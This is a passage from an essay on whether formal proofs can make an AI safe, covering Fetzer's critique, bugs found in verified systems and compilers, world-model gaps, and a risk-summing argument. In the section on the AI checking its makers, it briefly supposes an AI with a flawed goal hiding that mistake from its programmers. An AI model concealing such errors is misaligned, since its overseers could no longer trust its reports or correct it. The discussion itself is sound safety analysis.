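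De Millo and colleagues also feared that engineers who believed a system couldn't fail would remove its safeguards, so that any failure would be massive. They called this the Titanic effect. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, had made no special provision for handling errors while a program was running, because they expected every program to be verified. A proved AI would still need a backup in case something in the trusted base turned out to be false.

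### Can a theorem be about a machine?

In *Program verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) attacked verification on different grounds. He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which cause things to happen in physical machines. Deduction can establish facts about an algorithm, but we can learn what a physical machine will do only through observation, which never gives certainty. He concluded that no completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance was possible, even in theory.

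Fetzer was arguing against a position that someone had actually taken. The logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, quotes Hoare's claim that people could in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of executing it. That claim can't be right if the consequences include what happens when a chip overheats.

Barwise's 1989 article also describes the replies. Bevier and two colleagues argued that program verification, like physics, aims at highly accurate predictions, not mathematical certainty. A physical logic gate doesn't always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but it comes close enough for the mathematics to be useful. John Dobson and Brian Randell thought that supporters had oversold verification and that Fetzer had confused the reasons a program works with the evidence that it will. A proof provides evidence by ruling out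 certain kinds of error.

Barwise replied that every use of mathematics has the gap Fetzer described. A theorem about a bridge is really about a mathematical model of the bridge, and it holds for the real bridge only as far as the model fits. He thought computers were an unusually favourable case, because people build them and know quite well how they work.

Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offered a much shorter refutation of the claim that verification is impossible in every case. If a specification is so weak that everything satisfies it, a one-step proof shows that any program meets it, including one running on a real machine. Such a guarantee, however, has no practical value.

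Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, thinks Fetzer's argument works only against people who believe proof makes testing unnecessary. McCarthy, for example, described the goal of verification as eliminating the need to test a program on cases. Fetzer was right to argue against that goal, but he was wrong to infer that proofs about programs have little value.

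His objection doesn't refute Yudkowsky's limited theorem, which assumes that the transistors work properly. But engineers still have to justify that assumption, and attackers can exploit a machine even when all its transistors work. Muehlhauser noted that computers use power and give off radiation, and that attackers have broken encryption by analysing measurements of both. The usual security proofs don't account for such measurements.

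A proof about Friendliness might need to describe people as well as computers. Barwise's reassurance about computers also doesn't extend to people, because nobody designed them to fit a mathematical model, as engineers do with chips.

### Where verified systems have failed

By 2017 there was enough verified software to see which parts of the trusted base cause trouble. Fonseca and colleagues read the code of their three systems, tested them with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs:

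| System | Code connecting the proved part to the outside | Specification | Verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The researchers searched for more than eight months and found no mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the computers keep their data consistent. These protocols are notoriously hard to program. The researchers counted 12 protocol bugs in one year's bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs, with at least one in each system. They warned against comparing the total numbers of bugs, since the unproved systems were far larger and had many more users, but the proofs seemed to work for the parts of the systems they covered.

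Most of the problems came from wrong assumptions about things the proofs relied on but did not cover. Chapar's proof assumed that the network delivers each message exactly once, but the system used a network service that could lose or duplicate messages. Verdi periodically saved a copy of its data to disk but deleted the old copy before the new one was safely in place, so a crash between those steps would lose the data.

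One Verdi failure occurred while proved code was running. When a computer that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, a function on another computer ran out of memory and crashed. The proof covered the function's results but not its memory use.

The tests that Fonseca and colleagues built for these boundaries could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The code at the boundaries was typically only a few hundred lines long. A proof can therefore make testing much easier, because testers know where to concentrate. But all three systems were research prototypes, and 16 bugs are too few to support firm percentages.

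An earlier study of compilers, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011), found much the same pattern. The team wrote a tool that generates random programs, ran each program through several compilers and compared the results. If two results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without any warning.

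One of the 11 compilers, CompCert, came with a proof. Yang and colleagues found six bugs that made it produce wrong code, all in the part that first processes the programmer's text, which the proof didn't cover. They traced two more bugs to CompCert's mathematical description of a processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number. Another tool caught the resulting invalid instructions. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the early processing. Yang and colleagues tested a later version for about six years of processor time and found no wrong code.

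A proof about the design alone leaves a larger gap. Verdi runs the Raft protocol, which has a formal specification, and other programmers have implemented that specification without proving anything about their code. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, from Antithesis, describes what can go wrong in such programs. Antithesis, which sells software testing, still considers a formal specification a great starting point and expects that programs written without one would have many more bugs.

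According to Paulson, the seL4 team still tests the kernel code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations that the proof doesn't cover, the kernel's speed, and whether it works with other software. The team also tests proved code to check that the specification describes what people expected.

### From the model to the world

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers in charge doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The moon had risen, and the station's radar signals were reflecting off it. Smith argued that a proof would probably not have helped, because the program had worked correctly according to its model of the world, which did not include the moon.

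Smith also argued that a simulation can't fill this gap. Programmers base a simulation on a model too, so if they have forgotten the moon in one, they will probably forget it in the other. To test the model, they have to let the system act and compare the results with the model's predictions. When a robot reaches for a wheel on a conveyor belt, for example, it soon detects whether the wheel is where the model predicted. But this method requires good sensors and, as Smith noted, the chance to recover from small mistakes, so nobody could have used it to test a missile-defence system in a real nuclear war.

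McCarthy was more optimistic about proofs of a program's effects on the world. He imagined a program that directs planes at an airport. One specification might require the program to clear a plane to land only after it detects that the last one has left the runway. The program's text and the rules of the programming language are enough to prove that it meets this specification. Another specification might require that the planes land safely. Proving that also requires a theory of sensors, radios, aircraft and pilots, including whether pilots obey. With such a theory, one could prove that a program that meets the first specification also meets the second.

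Yudkowsky's distinction between an AI that always tries to be Friendly and one that produces Friendly outcomes has the same structure. McCarthy shows how to state the missing premises precisely, but he doesn't provide them. Smith claimed in 1985 that there was no theory of how models relate to the world. Engineers can manage without a general theory for well-studied systems such as bridges, because they have measured many of them. But an AI that transforms society would apply its model in conditions that nobody has measured.

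### When anything changes

De Millo and colleagues saw no reason to think that a changed program would be easier to verify than the original, even if only one line was different. The record of the seL4 kernel is less bleak, since redoing the proof took days after some changes, though a year after others. AI has since greatly reduced the effort this work takes.

But a new proof covers only the change in the code. Suppose a hospital starts using its insulin pumps for children. The code, the chip and the proof stay the same, but the trusted base assumes a range of 1 to 3 per unit, which may be wrong for children. Someone has to notice that. A self-modifying AI might prove every rewrite correct and still change the world so much that its original model of people no longer applied.

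### Asking the AI to check its makers

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to help check that its specification matched its programmers' intentions. In the 2005 message that defined Friendliness as an invariant, he wrote that he wanted to "verify the invariant against the programmers", as well as the code against the invariant. The theory would describe the programmers as fallible people whose decisions helped bring about the AI. The AI would then examine everything that led to its creation and report whatever a human would call a mistake. It might notice, for example, that its programmers had defined reward as a number in memory but had talked for months about satisfied users.

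He hoped the AI could formally verify this framework with perhaps 90% probability, compared with near certainty for the transistors. He also wanted to apply the framework to itself, to confirm that it checked what people meant it to check. He said he was still trying to work out how to do this.

The proposal is partly circular. To compare the invariant with the programmers' intentions, the AI needs an account of what an intention is, and the programmers must supply at least the beginnings of it. If they get it wrong, the AI may approve a bad invariant, and may also approve the faulty account because it uses that same account to check it. An AI that already pursues a bad invariant might also have a reason to hide the mistake.

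A check can be partly circular and still provide evidence. Suppose that 10 in every 100 specifications are wrong, and that the AI catches 8 of those 10 and raises no false alarms. It passes 92 specifications, of which 2 are wrong, so passing the check lowers the chance that a specification is wrong from 10% to about 2%. But if every mistake in a specification also distorts the AI's judgement so that it misses the mistake, the AI passes all 100 and the chance stays at 10%.

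A report of a mistake is more useful than a clean report, because the programmers can check the flagged definition themselves even if they don't trust the AI. This favours running the check before the AI has the invariant as its goal, or giving the job to a separate system that has no stake in the result. McCarthy could reasonably assume that a bug in a proof checker wouldn't happen to protect itself, but nobody can assume this about an AI that pursues goals.

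### Adding up the doubts

Suppose the builders estimate the chance of a serious error in each part of their case for an AI. They put it at one in a million for the proof, one in 10,000 for the machine, 1% for the world model and 10% for the specification. These figures are only illustrative. The chance that at least one part is wrong can't be more than their sum:

0.000001 + 0.0001 + 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.110101, or about 11%.

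This limit holds whether or not the errors are related. Making the proof a thousand times more reliable would leave the limit at about 11%, while halving the doubt about the specification would lower it to about 6%.

The proof is still useful. If the builders would have put the chance of a serious bug in the code at 30% without it, the limit would have been about 41%. The proof removes nearly all of that 30%, so a better proof could remove almost nothing more.

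The sum covers only the errors that somebody thought to list. The designers of the warning station in Greenland could have made the same calculation without including the moon. But an error doesn't always lead to disaster, so the chance of a bad outcome from the listed errors may be well below 11%.

Rewrites don't add to the 10% doubt as long as the specification stays the same. But if each of 1,000 rewrites carried an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a damaging hardware error, the total hardware risk would be about 9.5%. Yudkowsky's argument that proof stops risks from accumulating therefore also requires hardware that detects and corrects its own errors.

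### What each side would accept

Those who want theory first would accept a machine-checked theorem that the AI keeps its invariant through every rewrite as long as the chips work, together with good evidence that the invariant means what its authors intended. In 2005, Yudkowsky thought that evidence could fall well short of certainty. A long record of good behaviour would not be enough for those who want theory first. By the calculation above, they should now spend most of their effort on the 10%.

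Supporters of guaranteed outputs would accept a proof that any output that passes the verifier keeps the risk of harm below an agreed limit, even without a theorem about the AI's goals. The proof would rely on a world model that experts have compared with reality and a monitor that switches to a backup when predictions fail. A hostile network inside the insulin pump could meet this standard but would fail Yudkowsky's. The 1% figure for the world model may be realistic for a pump, but nobody has justified such a figure for an AI that can do almost anything.

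People who rely on testing would accept a safety case with a measured failure rate low enough for a stated use, and a tested way to notice and undo failures. They can welcome a proof as evidence about one component. Smith thought people already judged most programs by whether they had worked reliably where they were used, with proof as extra insurance at best. An AI with a perfect theorem and no record of use would not meet this standard, and a new model or a new use would need fresh evidence.
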